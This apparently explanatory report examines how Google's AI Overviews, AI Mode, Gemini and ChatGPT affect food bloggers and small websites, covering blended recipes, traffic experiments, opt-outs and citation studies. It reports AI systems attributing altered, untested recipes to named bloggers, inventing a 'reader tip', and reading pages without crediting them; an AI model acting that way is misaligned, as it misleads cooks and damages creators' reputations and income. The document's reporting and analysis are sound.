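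## Recipe writers and Google's blended recipes

Like Tailwind Labs, food bloggers have lost visitors. Developers using Tailwind knew who made it, but Google has put some bloggers' names on recipes they never wrote. Google generates recipes mainly in AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries on the ordinary results page, and in AI Mode, a conversational search that answers in text instead of a list of links. Both can give a cook all the ingredients and steps, which leaves little reason to open a blogger's site.

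Adam and Joanne Gallagher have run the recipe site Inspired Taste since 2009, according to Food Blogger Pro. They call Google's blended recipes "Frankenstein recipes". In Iowa Public Radio's *Adam Gallagher of food blog Inspired Taste discusses the dangers* (2026), he says a model takes some ingredients from his site and a little from others, such as Love and Lemons or Natasha's Kitchen, and combines them.

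### How a recipe changes

In February 2026 the Gallaghers baked AI Mode's version of their key lime pie and posted a video comparing it with the original. PPC Land reports these differences:

| Ingredient | Inspired Taste's recipe | AI Mode's version |
|---|---|---|
| Egg yolks | 5 | 5 |
| Sweetened condensed milk | 1 can | 2 cans |
| Lime juice | Yes | Yes, but less |
| Lime zest | Yes | None |
| Sugar | Yes | None |
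| Cream | Yes | None |

The baking time also differed. AI Mode's pie used twice the milk but no extra yolks, so it had half as much egg per can of milk. It also had less than half as much lime juice per can. It was probably milkier and milder than the original, and it lacked the cream that the Gallaghers think sets their pie apart.

The Gallaghers got a different recipe almost every time they searched. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, had received another one in January from Gemini, Google's chatbot. He was trying Personal Intelligence, a feature that tailors answers to the user's Google data, which showed that he often visited Inspired Taste. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personal Intelligence Creates AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026) reports that, according to Adam Gallagher, the recipe had too little lime juice, no cream and the wrong baking time. It also recommended three yolks as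 a secret tip from the site's readers, but Gallagher said they had never suggested this.

Nobody has traced the second can of milk or the three yolks to a particular website. Robby Stein, a Google vice-president who works on Search, said in an interview quoted by PPC Land that AI Mode splits a question into dozens of related searches, which he called "googling under the hood". The changes could have come from those searches or from the model's training.

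A Christmas cake by Eb Gargano, who writes the blog Easy Peasy Foodie, offers a better clue to how a wrong number gets in. According to The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, an AI version of her cake had people baking a 6-inch cake for 3 to 4 hours. Easy Peasy Foodie's *Small Round Christmas Cake (6 Inch Tin)* needs less than an hour, but the blog also has a bigger cake, Easy Peasy Foodie's *Easy Peasy Traditional Christmas Cake*, that takes much longer:

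| | Gargano's small cake | Gargano's traditional cake | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 6 inches | 8 inches | 6 inches |
| Oven | 160°C | 165°C, then 150°C after an hour | 160°C |
| Time | 35–45 minutes | 3 hours | 3–4 hours |

The AI version has the tin and temperature of the small cake and roughly the baking time of the large one, which contains more than three times as much flour. Gargano told Bloomberg that "you'd end up with charcoal". The baking time may have come from the large cake, but this is a guess, since other writers' traditional fruit cakes also bake for hours.

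Both of Gargano's recipes work because somebody baked them, and she is careful when giving advice about anything she hasn't baked. In 2020 a reader asked how long to bake half the traditional mixture. Gargano replied that she had not tried it, guessed about an hour and three-quarters, and advised checking after an hour and a half. Adam Gallagher complains that AI models don't express this kind of uncertainty and will "boldly say, this is going to be delicious".

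Some answers are closer to copies than blends. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes a Google answer for chicken and dumplings with the same amounts, cooking times and tips about dropping the dumplings in with a spoon as the Gallaghers' recipe. Google's version would probably have worked, but a cook who used it had no need to visit Inspired Taste.

### When credit does harm

Most creators in earlier cases wanted their names on the AI's output, but the Gallaghers want theirs removed. According to PPC Land, they told NBC News in December 2025 that Google had presented an AI-written banana bread cake recipe as one of Inspired Taste's. The Inspired Taste name gives people a reason to trust a recipe nobody has tested, and if the cake fails, they may well blame the Gallaghers.

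A link does not prevent this. Adam Gallagher saw no link to his site in Gabe's pie recipe, but Gabe later said Gemini had provided links to the source. A cautious cook could have opened one and compared the two versions, but people choose a familiar blogger partly so they don't have to check.

The false credit can also keep people from reaching a site they were already looking for. Adam Gallagher says that when someone searches for "Inspired Taste hummus", ChatGPT may respond with a complete recipe and describe it as his site's popular, highly rated hummus.

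It is hard to say how much damage this has done. When the Gallaghers warned their readers, many replied that a recipe had recently failed and that AI might be the reason. They could easily be wrong, because recipes written by people fail too. The pie video is also weak evidence. The Gallaghers chose a version that would be edible and said they preferred their own, but when Gabe asked how bad the other one was, they did not say.

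Other tests suggest that the recipes vary in quality. In The Verge Today, a writer describes a cake that came out moist but dense and gummy because Google's chatbot had doubled the eggs. Katie Kraus, who led a study of AI recipes at Utah State University, said it made sense that some turn out well, since they draw on existing recipes, but called them "a gamble" for more complicated dishes. A food safety specialist told NBC that an AI recipe could give the wrong temperature for chicken, though she did not describe a case of anyone falling ill.

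An experiment could measure the harm to a blogger's reputation. Researchers could give two groups of cooks the same faulty recipe, put a blogger's name on only one group's copies, and later ask everyone whether they would use that blogger's site.

Google could protect the Gallaghers' reputation by removing their name from altered recipes, but neither that nor reproducing their recipes accurately would bring back any visitors. The Gallaghers have said that even a completely accurate AI version with a small link would compete with them unfairly.

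### What bloggers say they have lost

The best-known figures come from the Bloomberg investigation, published just before Thanksgiving in November 2025 and summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers*. Many food creators reported that their traffic from Google had fallen by 30% to 80%. Carrie Forrest of Clean Eating Kitchen said she had lost 80% of both her traffic and her revenue in two years and had laid off her team. Her account is unusual because it includes lost income and jobs as well as lost traffic.

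The 40% fall that Search Engine Land gives for Gargano's recipe traffic was for her turkey recipe, according to Fortune's *AI slop recipes are taking over the internet*, another copy of the Bloomberg article. Adam Gallagher reported a 30% fall in the click-through rate for his cocktails, which is the share of people who click on his link after Google shows it to them. If 100 out of every 1,000 used to click, 70 do now. This rate is more useful than a count of visits because a drop in searches for cocktails would not by itself lower it, but it could still fall if Google moved his link further down the page.

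These reports are self-selected. Bloomberg spoke with 22 independent food creators, according to Tangermann's *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*, and bloggers whose traffic had collapsed had more reason to talk to a reporter than those who were doing well. The figures show that some businesses suffered badly, but not how the average food blog did.

They also don't establish that AI answers were the cause. Bloggers' traffic could have fallen for several other reasons:

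- Google changed how it ranks websites, notably in September 2023 and March 2024, and many small publishers lost much of their search traffic afterwards.
- AI-run websites copied whole catalogues of recipes, according to several bloggers. They rewrote the instructions, altered the photographs and even generated pictures of the bloggers' families.
- AI-made recipes also spread on Pinterest and Facebook, where they compete with real ones for attention.
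- Some cooks now ask ChatGPT or watch short videos instead of searching Google.

Forrest's decline began two years before the article, in November 2023. That was soon after the first of those ranking changes and about six months before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, so AI Overviews can't have started the decline, though they may have made it worse. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare people who see AI summaries with similar people who don't.

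Sarah Leung and her family have spent years writing reference pages about Chinese ingredients for their site, The Woks of Life. She said that people who look up one of these ingredients on Google now mostly see an AI summary, which often relies on the family's own pages. These pages are probably more at risk of losing readers than recipes are, because a two-sentence summary may satisfy someone who only wants to know what an ingredient is, while a cook has to follow a recipe step by step.

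### Why copyright helps little

As with the mechanic's article, copyright covers a blogger's wording and pictures but not the ingredients or the method, so the Gallaghers cannot stop anyone from making a pie with five yolks and a can of condensed milk. They might have a claim over the chicken and dumplings if Google's answer repeated enough of their wording. Their claim over the key lime pie is much weaker because AI Mode changed most of it. Copyright law therefore helps them least with heavily altered recipes, which do the most harm to their reputation.

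The photographs are a better basis for a copyright claim. The Gallaghers say Google has shown their pictures next to altered recipes without permission. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), an American appeals court allowed Google to show small copies of photographs in its image search, largely because the copies directed people to the original pages. That reasoning is less convincing when the picture illustrates a recipe that isn't on the original page.

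Trademark law might also help with the false credit. In 1976 another American appeals court stopped ABC from showing heavily cut Monty Python programmes, partly because presenting a mutilated version as the group's own work could mislead the public. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Dastar* limited trademark claims by authors whose names a seller had left off, but the Gallaghers object to their name being included. A court would still have to decide whether cooks believe that an AI answer comes from Inspired Taste, and suing Google would be expensive for a couple with a recipe site.

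### Google's reply and its changes

Google told Bloomberg that AI Overviews were "a helpful starting point" and that people still clicked through to real recipes. John Mueller, who speaks for Google Search to website owners, had said in July 2025 that clicks from pages with AI Overviews were "of higher quality" because visitors were likely to stay longer. Longer visits can bring in more advertising money, but a blogger who has lost 30% of visits must earn 43% more from each remaining visit to keep the same advertising income, and one who has lost 80% must earn five times as much.

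On 1 December 2025, Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, announced that AI Mode would include more links, with short explanations of why they might be worth opening. Adam Gallagher replied the next day that searches for his site by name still produced error-filled recipes with his photographs and videos. Some had no citation to his recipe page, and others had the wrong citation. He asked for an official way to report such problems.

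At the end of December, Gabe repeated several of the searches that the Gallaghers had complained about and found no blended recipes, with Inspired Taste's own pages ranking prominently, according to Search Engine Roundtable. This improvement either did not last or did not extend to all of Google's products, since Gemini and AI Mode produced the two false key lime pie recipes over the next six weeks.

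In early March 2026, Google tested a box in its ordinary search results that led people into AI Mode. The Gallaghers said it appeared even when people searched for Inspired Taste by name. They complain in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Recipe Widget Sucks Searchers Into AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026) that AI Mode still showed full blended recipes by default and cited only other websites.

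That same month, Stein said Google had heard the criticism and was updating AI Mode to better connect people with recipe creators. SEO Sherpa's *Google Adds New Visual Elements for Recipes in AI Mode* (2026) describes the result as a panel where users could tap a dish to see a brief overview and links to recipe sites.

A second update, around 1 July, put links at the top of AI Mode's answers. Schwartz reports in *Google makes recipes in AI Mode more publisher friendly* that for some recipes the links show the creator's name, the ratings and the number of ingredients. This improves credit because it names the people behind actual recipes and gives cooks an easy way to reach them.

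But AI Mode still blended recipes after the update, so a cook may now see a link to the Gallaghers' pie recipe above an inaccurate version of it. Android Authority's *Google tweaks AI Mode to highlight recipe creators* (2026) quotes a food writer who called the update a step in the right direction but said the full AI recipes still ranged from "verbatim plagiarism to wildly inaccurate representations" of the originals.

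Nobody has published figures showing whether the changes brought visitors back. Google could answer this by releasing the share of AI Mode recipe searches that ended in a click to a recipe site, before and after each update. Bloggers could compare their own traffic, but they would need to allow for the season, since baking recipes get far more visitors in December than in July.

### Readers who come directly

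Some bloggers try to depend less on Google. Gargano offers readers weekly recipes by email and a free four-week meal plan. The Gallaghers make videos and answer questions in their comment section, which helps readers see that real people have tested the food. SEO Sherpa, a marketing agency, claims that creators with newsletters, video channels or loyal communities have done best over the past two years. It gives no figures for this, and it sells help with finding audiences outside Google.

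Each alternative has limits. Video does not keep a recipe out of AI answers, as the Gallaghers' complaint about their own videos shows. A paywall can block AI companies' crawlers from the full recipe, but it turns away casual visitors, whose page views earn ad revenue. Email reaches existing readers without Google's help, but bloggers still need new subscribers, many of whom first find them through search.

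## An experiment that removed Google's AI summaries

The food bloggers who lost Google traffic could not tell how much of the loss AI Overviews had caused. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment that can separate the effect of these summaries from other causes. In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to remove the summaries from some people's search results for two weeks, while other people still saw them.

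### How it worked

Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to search mainly with Google and use Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. The study's browser extension checked that they had browsed actively over the previous 20 days, which kept out people who used their computers mostly for paid surveys. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people began the first questionnaire and 1,065 ended up in the study. The researchers excluded 19 people who rated search results for Google, because they don't search like ordinary users.

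Chance decided which of three groups each person joined:

| Group | People | What they saw when they searched |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries shown | 396 | Google's ordinary results, with an AI Overview whenever Google provided one |
| Summaries hidden | 374 | The same results without the AI Overview |
| AI Mode | 295 | Google's conversational search, whatever they typed |

When the extension hid a summary, it moved the other results up to fill the gap, so the page looked normal. In the first two groups, more than 95% of people said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

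Google produced a summary for about 41% of searches. For those searches, Agarwal and Sen's revised paper of June 2026 gives these results:

| | Summary hidden | Summary shown | Effect of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search (clicks on unpaid links to outside websites) | 0.62 | 0.37 | Down 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches (the user visits no outside website) | 54% | 73% | Up 34.5% |

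In other words, 100 searches sent websites 62 visits without the summaries and 37 with them. Clicks on advertisements did not change.

Hiding the summaries raised clicks by about 68%, from 0.37 to 0.62. Some press reports wrongly give the increase as 39.8%, which is how much lower clicks were with the summaries than without them.

Three findings support the result. When a search triggered no summary, the first two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups, and Sen says in Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that hiding the summaries raised clicks again. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that a second randomised experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, also found a fall of about 40%.

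People who saw the summaries didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more. In the paper's first draft, from April, participants made about 98 searches each in two weeks, and hiding the summaries gave websites seven or eight more visits per person.

### Which clicks disappeared

The summaries reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. In the April draft, a summary at the top cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. When the summary was lower down, there were 0.69 clicks per search without it and 0.68 with it.

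When a summary appeared at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 without a summary. The second got 0.04 instead of 0.09, and the third got 0.02 instead of 0.05. All three lost roughly half their clicks or more, so ranking first did not protect a website from the loss.

A summary at the top of the page may answer the question, and it also pushes every link down the screen. The extension undid both effects, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one matters. The results for summaries lower on the page suggest that position matters a lot, but Google chose where to put them, and it may have put them lower for questions where people wanted to visit a website anyway. If position is the main cause, Google could restore many of the lost visits by moving the summary down, or by showing only a line or two until the user asks for more.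 Agarwal raised both ideas in the interview with Seufert, but doubted that Google would adopt them without pressure from regulators.

The type of search matters too. Informational searches, where people want to learn something, made up 71% of the total, and summaries reduced clicks to websites by 0.26 per search. The researchers found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something, though they had fewer of these searches to work with. Someone who asks how to straighten a bicycle wheel may be happy with the first answer they see, while someone who types "Inspired Taste" into Google already knows which website they want.

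### Did people miss the summaries?

At the end of the two weeks, people with and without the summaries gave Google the same score for overall satisfaction, about 4 out of 5. Their scores for the quality of the information and the ease of finding it hardly differed either.

The summaries may still be useful. Agarwal told Seufert that they may save people a little effort each time, which nobody would remember two weeks later. But the questionnaire could detect a large change, because people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. Many others had already left that group by removing or bypassing the extension, and they had probably liked AI Mode even less. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 among people with ordinary results and summaries. Because so many people dropped out, Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode figures as exploratory.

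The main result also has limits. All the participants were paid volunteers using desktop computers, and a summary can completely fill a phone's smaller screen. The experiment tested Google's design from early 2026, and Google has since made some of its links more prominent. The experiment also measured visits to websites, not income.

### Google's position

Google does not appear to have responded directly to this experiment, but it has disputed similar findings. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that Google still sent billions of clicks to websites every day, that total clicks were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that their average quality had risen. Search Engine Roundtable objected that Google had published no data. It also pointed out that AI Overviews had launched in the United States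 more than a year before, so a comparison with the previous year could not show how clicks had changed when they launched.

Agarwal and Sen tested the claim about quality by measuring how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a website within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed between people who saw the summaries and people who didn't. If the summaries had mainly removed pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer, with fewer quick exits and returns to Google.

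Sen conceded to Seufert that Google might measure quality by something else, such as purchases, which the extension could not record. Google may also be referring to clicks on the links inside the summaries. Agarwal and Sen wrote in their article about the experiment that those links account for about 8% of clicks, too few to study separately.

Google's claim that total clicks are stable could be true even if the summaries cut clicks per search by 40%, if people search more each year. The total could also hold steady while large sites gain visits and small ones lose them. Google has the figures that would show whether this is happening but has not published them.

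### Two studies without an experiment

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had already found a similar gap in people's browsing records. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 American adults during March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

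Pew's percentages are lower than those in the experiment, partly because Pew looked only at the next page each person opened. The relative difference is similar in both studies, since Pew's 8% is 47% less than its 15%.

The Pew study could not show that summaries caused the difference. Google tends to provide them for questions, many of which need only a short answer, and this could also explain the gap. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of the searches and for each person's habits, and the gap remained. But they collected copies of the results pages in April, after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary in between. In a statement quoted by PPC Land, a Google spokesperson said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The experiment avoids both the delay in collecting pages and the differences between searches, because it recorded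 each page as the person saw it and hid summaries at random.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Wikipedia's published counts of each article's visits from search engines to compare about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French ones. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but did not start doing so in the European Union until early 2025.

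Search visits fell in all three languages over 2024, so the researchers looked for an extra fall in English. Suppose the German article on bicycle wheels went from 1,000 visits a month to 900, a fall of 10%. The English article, with 5,000 visits, should then have dropped to 4,500. If it dropped to 4,255 instead, it was 5.45% below the expected number. The average shortfall was 5.45% in the comparison with German and 4.82% in the comparison with French. These figures suggest that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

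The 5% fall is an average over everyone who reached English Wikipedia from a search engine, most of whom saw no summary, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40% fall. About 40% of the site's traffic comes from the United States, so if all the lost visits were American, American visits fell by about 13%. Google was also showing summaries for far fewer searches in 2024 than in 2026.

The exact size of the Wikipedia effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper put it at about 15%, and a comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives 16.5%. The method also assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews, but they had already drifted apart slightly before May 2024. By the researchers' own test, the result holds only if later drift was less than about 40% of the largest earlier drift, or 35% for French, which leaves little room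 for error. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the researchers' measure of search visits.

### What the mechanic might lose

Suppose the bicycle mechanic's website would get 10,000 visits a month from Google if AI Overviews did not exist, and that 42% of those visits come from searches that now trigger a summary. That is about the share of searches that triggered one in the experiment. She would lose 39.8% of those 4,200 visits, or about 1,670, which would reduce her total search traffic by 17%.

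The experiment is a rough check on this. Across all searches in the April draft, whether or not they triggered a summary, people averaged 0.64 clicks per search when summaries were hidden and 0.52 when they were shown, a fall of 19%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a website with advertisements earns about $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At those rates, the mechanic loses $15 to $51 a month in advertising income if each lost visitor would have read one page. Lost sales of her repair manual could easily cost her more. If one visitor in 500 buys it, she sells three fewer copies a month.

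Her real losses could be much higher, because nearly all her articles answer the sort of question that triggers a summary. She would lose about 3,180 visits a month if 80% of her visits came from such searches, and 3,980 if all of them did.

### Do small sites lose more?

Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, found that visits from search fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones, according to Axios.

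AI Overviews alone don't explain a fall of 60%. Even if every search triggered a summary, the average effect would be about 40%. If every summary were also at the top of the page, it would be about 47%. With the mechanic's more realistic figure of 17%, other causes must account for most of the small publishers' losses:

| Publishers | Search visits left out of every 100 | Left if AI Overviews alone had taken 17% | Further fall due to other causes |
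|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 83 | 52% |
| Medium | 53 | 83 | 36% |
| Large | 78 | 83 | 6% |

This rough estimate assumes that summaries affect all three groups equally and that none had lost any visits to them before the two years began. Still, AI Overviews could explain most of what large publishers lost, while small publishers must either have lost visits for other reasons too or have lost much more than average to the summaries.

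The second possibility is plausible. Many people search for a big newspaper by name, and the experiment found no clear effect on searches for a particular website. Small sites depend more on people who don't know them and are searching for answers to questions. But nobody has shown that summaries harm small sites more. Sen told Seufert that he feared smaller publishers might lose the most, but that a thousand participants were too few to study separate groups of websites.

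As with the food bloggers, other possible causes include Google's ranking changes and competition from AI-written websites. Even a well-known publisher can lose much of its search traffic for reasons that have little to do with summaries. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews existed for only the last of those three years.

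A 60% fall in search visits also means a smaller fall in total visits. A site that gets half its visits from search would lose 30% of its total. In Chartbeat's data, publishers' total traffic fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025.

### Where ChatGPT sends people

Some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examines this using desktop browsing records from American households between October 2024 and July 2025. ChatGPT gained the ability to search the web during that time.

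People visited an outside website in 5.4% of their ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of their Google searches. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because a session can contain many questions, and people often use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, like drafting a letter. In total, the households in the study reached outside websites 31.5 million times from Google and 168,000 times from ChatGPT, a ratio of 187 to 1. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in the ten months.

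ChatGPT also sent people to different kinds of websites. The figures below compare each kind's share of the visits that came from ChatGPT with its share of the visits that came from Google:

| Kind of website | ChatGPT's share minus Google's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reference | +13.1 |
| Software and online tools | +8.8 |
| Academic research | +5.4 |
| Programming | +4.7 |
| Social media | −15.7 |
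| Any site that lives on advertising | −27.5 |

The last row is bad news for food bloggers and the mechanic, who depend on advertisements. The best news for small sites is that ChatGPT spread its visits more evenly than Google. Shi and colleagues calculated an index that is 0 when every website gets the same number of visits and 1 when one website gets them all. It was 0.0055 for ChatGPT and 0.0191 for Google, which sends many people to large sites such as Reddit and Amazon. A small site therefore has a better chance of getting some of ChatGPT's visits, but ChatGPT sends very few.

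Households that started using ChatGPT searched more at first, but 20 to 30 weeks later their use of Google, Bing and Yahoo was down by about 39%. Shi and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused this. A job seeker, for example, might start using ChatGPT and search heavily for a few weeks, then stop searching after finding a job.

In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. This is a better test because users did not choose the date. The researchers detected no overall change in how much existing users searched elsewhere, but households that had never searched much cut their searches by about 36%.

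ChatGPT had too few users at the time to explain much of the small publishers' losses. At its peak in these records, it reached about 8% of active households in a month, while Google reached 49%. If all those ChatGPT households had been average Google users and had cut their searches by 39%, Google would have lost about 6% of its searches. ChatGPT has since grown a great deal, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was handling a fifth as many searches as Google. It may now be both taking more visits from websites and sending more to them.

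### Evidence on the other side

Chartbeat's own earlier data, however, showed search visits to news sites holding steady. Those data may predate the worst losses, since Google showed summaries for 18% of searches in Pew's study and 41% in the experiment ten months later. A combined total can also hide losses at small sites. If one newspaper gets a million visits and a hundred blogs get a thousand each, the blogs could lose 60% of their visits and the total would fall by only about 5%.

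Publishers' own reports vary as well. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose search traffic over eight weeks in mid-2025 was down by a median of 10% from a year earlier. About a third of those reporting a change had gained visits.

People may be learning to look past the summaries. AdExchanger cites data from the marketing company Semrush showing that the share of searches with AI Overviews that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. However, Google was adding summaries to more kinds of searches that year, possibly including ones where people have to visit a website to get what they want. Agarwal and Sen ran their experiment after October and still found a large effect.

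Some sites benefit from being cited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study in which Reddit communities became more active after AI Overviews began to draw on them. But Google's summaries link to Reddit unusually often, and few small creators can expect to be linked as often.

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its own website in October and November 2024, with 37,561 readers. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the experiment. When readers used the site's search box, one group saw the usual list of articles. The other group also saw an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five articles.

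As on Google, people who saw AI answers opened fewer articles per search, in this case 18% fewer. But they also searched 29% more often, so each reader opened about 6% more articles in total. Their reading was also less concentrated on popular topics. The top ten topics made up 36.7% of what they read, counting both the AI answers and the articles they opened, compared with 41.1% for people without AI answers. AI answers can therefore lead readers to subjects they would otherwise have missed, which might help people who write about obscure subjects.

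Small creators can't count on the same benefit from Google. Every article in the experiment belonged to the Post, so the Post kept readers whichever link they chose. Google's users could go to any of millions of websites or to none, and the summaries did not make them search more. Lee and colleagues also warn that people could read about more topics but from fewer publishers.

### Why so few sites leave

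Until 2026, a website could stay out of AI Overviews only by giving up some or all of its traffic from ordinary search. In September 2025, an American judge, Amit Mehta, declined to make Google offer publishers a better way to opt out. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) quotes his complaint that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". Britain's competition regulator did order Google to offer one, and since 31 August 2026 any website in the world has been able to opt out of the summaries. Google says opting out does not affect a site's ranking in ordinary results.

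Hardly any websites have left Google's AI Overviews. Liu looked at 14,871 websites that already blocked some AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI training and other uses. A week after the opt-out setting became available to everyone, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of them. Results pages from the next ten weeks showed no sign that many sites left later.

Even if the summaries reduce clicks to websites by 40%, a website that opts out does not get those clicks back. Agarwal and Sen's extension removed the whole summary from the page, but if the mechanic opts out, Google can still write a summary from other cycling websites and put it above her link. She loses the few visitors who would have clicked on her name in the summary, and a competitor may get them instead.

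Google's AI features send some sites a sizable share of their visitors. Zyppy, a company that advises websites on search, withdrew from these features for most of September as a test. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that the visits lost from them came to about a fifth of the total, though Zyppy's ordinary listings may have gained a few. Liu notes that publishers who are hard to replace, or who act together, could threaten to leave in order to negotiate payment. The mechanic can't do that alone, because Google has plenty of other pages about bicycle wheels.

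## Tests of whether AI assistants cite their sources

An AI assistant (a chatbot or AI search tool) that uses the mechanic's article in an answer can link to it. Few readers follow such links, but a link is often the only credit a website gets from an assistant. Since 2025, several groups have tested how often assistants link to the pages they use and whether the links are correct.

### How an answer gets its links

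An assistant typically builds an answer with sources in five steps, and a small website can lose out to a larger one at any of them. Take the cycling magazine that summarised the mechanic's article, and a question about straightening a wheel:

| Step | What happens | How the magazine can get the link instead |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | The model turns the question into one or more web searches | The model adds the magazine's name, which it knows from training |
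| Ranked pages | A search engine returns a list of pages | The magazine ranks higher |
| Passages | The system gives the model text from the top pages | The mechanic's page is too far down the list |
| Written answer | The model writes from the passages and from its training | The magazine's short summary is easier to use |
| Links | The system attaches pages to statements | Both pages support the statement, but only the magazine gets a link |

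Search seems to affect which pages an AI assistant cites more than the pages' content or layout does. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days and collected 158,099 answers, most of them about American internet providers. When they repeated the questions in a way that exposed the searches, every page ChatGPT cited was one its own search had found. The search results explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website, while the pages' content and layout explained 2.8%.

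The mechanic can't easily prepare for these searches because the assistants wrote new queries for every answer, and their results rarely matched those of Google or Bing. Pages with a paragraph that closely matched one of the questions got more links from all three assistants. But summary boxes and lists of frequently asked questions, which consultants often recommend, made no clear difference between pages of the same website.

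### Precision and recall

Researchers often judge citations by two measures. Citation precision is the share of links that lead to a page supporting the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements in the answer that have such a link. Here is a short answer about wheels:

| Statement | Link | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A buckled wheel can rub on the brake | Magazine | Yes |
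| Two cable ties on the frame can show where it bends | Magazine | Yes |
| A ruler shows how far it bends | Forum | No |
| Small turns of the spokes are safest | Magazine | Yes |
| Most wheels take ten minutes | None | – |

Three of the four links support their statements, so precision is 75%. Three of the five statements have a supporting link, so recall is 60%. If the assistant dropped the forum link, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 60%.

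Precision and recall measure whether readers can check an answer, not whether it credits the right person. An assistant that cites the magazine's page could score 100% on both without mentioning the mechanic who came up with the cable-tie method, because the page does support the statement.

### The gap between reading and citing

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, looked for pages that assistants had read but not cited. They used records from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two models and compare the answers. After cleaning the data, they had 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, written by 11 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar, all of which could search the web.

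In the study, each answer's attribution gap was the number of relevant pages in the assistant's search log minus the number of pages the answer cited. The count of cited pages excluded invented links and links to pages missing from the log.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no page read | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no clickable source | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Pages read (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
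| Pages cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution gap (median) | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Strauss and colleagues summarize their results by saying that Sonar reads about ten relevant pages and cites three or four, but the median number cited in their table is five. Either way, Sonar left at least about half of those pages uncredited.

They also call it exploitation when a model answers from its training without searching. This is too harsh for questions that need no source, such as a simple sum. But 40% of answers about games and creative writing had no link, as did 44% of those about education, compared with 30% overall. Many small creators work in these fields. The answer to Daniel Tait's request for a new puzzle would have been better with a source, though a birthday poem doesn't need one.

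Because the assistants received different questions and read different numbers of pages, the researchers also used a statistical model to estimate the gap for a typical question about current affairs. They multiplied the estimated chance that an answer has any gap by the estimated size of the gap when there is one. Gemini had a 70.3% chance of leaving pages uncited and left about 4.3 when it did, which gives an average of 3.04. Sonar's average was 3.12. This is lower than its median of five in the table because the researchers assumed that every assistant had read five pages, and Sonar usually read twice as many.

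GPT-4o's estimated gap was only 0.18 pages, but this is probably a poor measure of how well it gave credit. Suppose an assistant reads ten pages about wheels and cites two. With a complete log, its gap is eight. If the company removes the eight uncited pages from the log before outsiders see it, the gap falls to zero. If the mechanic wrote one of those pages, she would have no evidence that the assistant had read it.

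Two signs suggest that OpenAI trimmed its logs like this. About 7% of the pages that GPT-4o cited were missing from its log, so either the log was incomplete or the model had cited them from memory. In a few informal tests, OpenAI's search interface showed far more website visits than the logs did.

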